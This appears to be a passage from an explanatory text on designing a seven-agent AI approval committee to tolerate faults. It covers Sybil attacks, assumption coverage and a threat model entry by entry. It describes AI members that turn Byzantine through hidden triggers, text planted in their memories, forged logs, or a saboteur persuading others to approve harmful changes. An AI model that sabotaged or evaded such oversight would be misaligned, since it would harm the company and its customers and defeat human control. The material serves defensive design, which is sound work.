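Chu also sorts attacks by the delay between planting them and the harm they cause. The harm may come within one model call, later in the same session, or in a later session through the agent's memory. In the slowest class, the delay can span any number of sessions, because a flaw in the weights stays inactive until triggered or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually.

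These four classes and seven layers of an agent system form a grid of 28 cells, into which Chu sorted 116 papers. The six cells for slow attacks on coordination, suppliers and governance make up 21% of the grid but contain only 6.3% of the entries. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested the two slowest classes. Chu did the sorting alone and no one else checked it, and the claim that the neglected threats are also the most severe is a judgement. Even so, a company that relies on published tests will probably know least about slow attacks.

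### One participant or seven?

The bound N > 3f is based on the number of members, so applying it requires the company to be able to tell whether two apparent members are really the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines what happens when it can't. An entity is a party that actually exists, such as a computer or its owner, and an identity is a name it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities and so casts many votes.

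If no trusted authority vouches for identities, a participant can tell two strangers apart only by setting them a task that one entity couldn't do alone. It might give each a computing puzzle with a short deadline. Douceur proved that such tests have severe limits:

- An entity with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests take place one after another, an entity can reuse the same resources and create as many identities as it likes.
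- If v accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, v faulty entities can admit any number of false identities.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest faulty entity can obtain several identities. With 60 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, it can obtain twelve.

If each faulty entity can hold g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. For example, if a system tolerates one faulty identity in three and each faulty entity can hold twelve identities, the system tolerates only one faulty entity in 36.

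Resource tests would be especially weak for AI agents, because anyone can rent more computing power and start another copy. The committee doesn't need them, because the company is the trusted authority that issues the seven signing keys and knows which agent holds each one. To mount a Sybil attack, a member would have to register a new key or use another member's. The risk is greater in a group that admits agents from other companies, because one hostile company could enter four agents under different names.

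Seven copies of one model under one operator may count as seven members or as one, depending on the kind of failure, even if each has a genuine key.

| Cause of the failure | Separate members among the seven copies |
|---|---|
| One agent's process crashes | Seven |
| A member misreads a request by chance | Close to seven |
| Three members read the same forged log | Five, because the three readers fail as one |
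| The model has a blind spot or a hidden trigger | One |
| A thief obtains the operator's administrator password | One |

The company should therefore set f to the largest number of votes that any single cause it wants to tolerate can control. Suppose three models hold the seven seats, with three, two and two votes. A hidden trigger in the first model can make three votes Byzantine together, and the bound fails because 7 is not more than 3 × 3. Four models with two, two, two and one votes would satisfy it, because one bad model controls at most two votes and 7 is more than 3 × 2. This calculation leaves out honest errors by the other members, so it gives only the minimum variety of models needed.

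### How much the assumptions limit the guarantee

A company that has counted its members correctly can still be wrong about how many are faulty. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a set of slides that restates ideas from his 1992 paper on the subject, uses the term assumption coverage for the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. Coverage limits what any design can promise:

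chance of failure ≤ chance of failure while the assumptions hold + chance that they do not hold.

Suppose the committee approves one harmful change in 10,000 as long as no more than one member is Byzantine, and this assumption fails in 1 case in 100. The company can promise a failure rate of at most 0.01% + 1%, or about 1%. A voting rule that failed only once in a million cases would hardly change that figure. Halving the chance that the assumption fails would cut it to about 0.5%.

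Designers who allow for arbitrary faults don't have to assume anything about how members fail, but they need more members. Powell compares designs in which each unit fails on average once in five years and has to work for ten hours. The table shows the chance of system failure calculated from these figures, assuming units fail independently.

| Design | If every failure is a crash | If 1 failure in 100 is not a crash |
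|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Two units, tolerating one crash | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 217,000 |
| Three units, tolerating two crashes | 1 in 84 billion | 1 in 146,000 |
| Seven units, tolerating two arbitrary faults | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 2.4 billion |

If every failure is a crash, three units are about 35 times more reliable than seven, because fewer units can fail. If one failure in 100 is not a crash, three units are thousands of times less reliable than seven. They are also less reliable than two, because each additional unit might fail in some way other than crashing. The three-unit design is the better choice only if fewer than about six failures in ten million are not crashes, and nobody could show that for a language model.

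The figure for seven units leaves out shared causes of failure. If one such cause disabled three of the seven once in a million missions, the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 2.4 billion to about 1 in a million. Assuming arbitrary faults therefore improves coverage of what a faulty member may do, but not of how many members become faulty together.

In another set of slides, Kopetz (2004) argues that designers need a precise statement of the faults they expect, which he calls a fault hypothesis. Without one, they can't know what to design for or what to test. He also recommends a "never-give-up" strategy for when the hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

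For the committee, such a strategy could be to keep every switched-off server intact and ready to restart for four months. If this prevents lasting harm in nine of ten cases where the assumptions break, the bound on the failure rate falls from about 1% to 0.11%, a much larger improvement than a perfect voting rule would bring.

### The committee's threat model in full

The company's first threat model allowed for two Byzantine members, which left no room for a single unusable vote from an honest member. The full version allows for one Byzantine member and includes e and u, the limits on errors by honest members. Five approvals still carry a change.

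| Entry | What the company assumes or requires | Evidence | If this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and identities | Seven agents have one vote and one signing key each. Only the company can issue keys. | The key register matches the list of running agents. | Software stops all votes until the company has revoked the extra keys. |
| Byzantine members | At most one member is Byzantine (f = 1). It may do anything its access allows. | Tests with temptations and planted triggers, and records of past incidents | With two, the committee stays safe but may stall. With three, it has no guarantee. The company suspends suspects and sends requests to human engineers. |
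| Honest errors | At most two honest members approve the same harmful change (e = 2), and at most one fails to give a sound change a usable approval (u = 1). | Resilience curves and joint tests on requests with known answers, repeated every 30 days and after any change of model or tools | With e = 4, a harmful change can pass. With u = 2, a sound one can fail. The company stops voting on that type of request. |
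| Shared causes | Every member runs on a different model, no provider supplies more than two, and members check different evidence. | Contracts, version records and counts of joint failures | The company treats members with a common cause as one and recalculates the threshold. |
| Outside attacker | An outsider knows the voting rules, can plant text for one member to read, and may keep trying for months. The model excludes anyone with an administrator password. | Attack exercises and searches of members' memories | The company clears planted text from messages and memories before restarting members. |
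| Channels | Members message one another directly and sign each vote. An answer that takes over an hour counts as missing. | Measured response times, and attempts to forge or replay a vote | A late change fails, and the engineer can submit it again. |
| Actions that need a quorum | Switching off systems, deleting data and changing access rights require five approvals. | Attempts to carry out each action with one member's credentials | Software blocks the action and alerts an engineer. |
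| Actions that escape it | A member may read the systems it reviews, run a limited number of searches and message colleagues. | Access logs | The company withdraws the member's access. |
| Property protected | Non-Byzantine members record the same decision. No approved change stops a listed service within four months or exposes customer data. Sound changes eventually pass. | Rehearsals on copies of systems, and a review of every past change after four months | Engineers restart the old system, and the company corrects the entry that proved false. |

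The limit of two members per provider gives the company some protection beyond f = 1. If an attacker took over both models from one provider, the two Byzantine members and two mistaken honest ones would have only four votes, one too few to pass a harmful change. But the committee might also stop approving sound changes, because only four usable approvals could remain.

Some entries affect one another. A Byzantine member can persuade honest members to approve a harmful change, so the company would underestimate e if it measured honest errors only in committees without a saboteur. It needs to plant a persuasive saboteur and count how many of the other members approve the change. The one-hour deadline also affects u, because every forty-minute check would have produced an unusable vote under the earlier ten-minute limit.

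Even with signed votes, a correctly approved change can do harm if the situation has changed since the vote. For example, someone may connect a new program to the old server five minutes after the fifth approval. He and Yu tie each vote to a fingerprint of the request, the state of the system and the evidence package. If the software checks that state again just before it acts, it can send an outdated approval back to the committee.

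The entry with the weakest evidence is f = 1. Three hundred test runs without a second Byzantine member would support the claim that the assumption breaks in fewer than 1% of similar cases, provided the tests could detect such a member. A model that misbehaves only on an untested trigger would pass all of them. With only this evidence, the inequality for assumption coverage means the company couldn't promise a failure rate much below 1% through voting alone, however carefully it chose the threshold. Being able to restart an old server matters so much because it still helps when this estimate is wrong.

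If a member leaks customer records, nobody can make them secret again, so the company has to prevent leaks by limiting what each member can read and where it can send messages.

### Changing one entry

Suppose the company replaces the seven models with seven copies of the best one, because a single contract is easier to manage. At first, only the threat model's entry for shared causes changes, but several other entries no longer hold.

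A hidden trigger in the model would now make all seven members Byzantine at once. Even without a trigger, a blind spot that misleads every copy on 2% of harmful changes would raise e from 2 to 6 at an accepted risk of 1%, and no threshold would be safe. A provider outage would silence all seven members, but the design allows for only one silent Byzantine member and one unusable honest vote.

Voting among the copies can still correct chance misreadings and keep the committee working when one agent crashes. To stop harmful changes, the company now needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. It could require software to test every change on a replica of its systems first. Each change would then need this test as well as the five approvals, and would have to wait if the test system were unavailable.

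If the rehearsal catches 95% of the harmful changes that the blind spot lets through, about 0.1% of all harmful changes still pass because of the blind spot. The 95% must apply to the changes the model overlooks, not just to harmful changes in general. A rehearsal that runs payroll for one month would miss the key that payroll needs once a quarter, just as the seven copies did.
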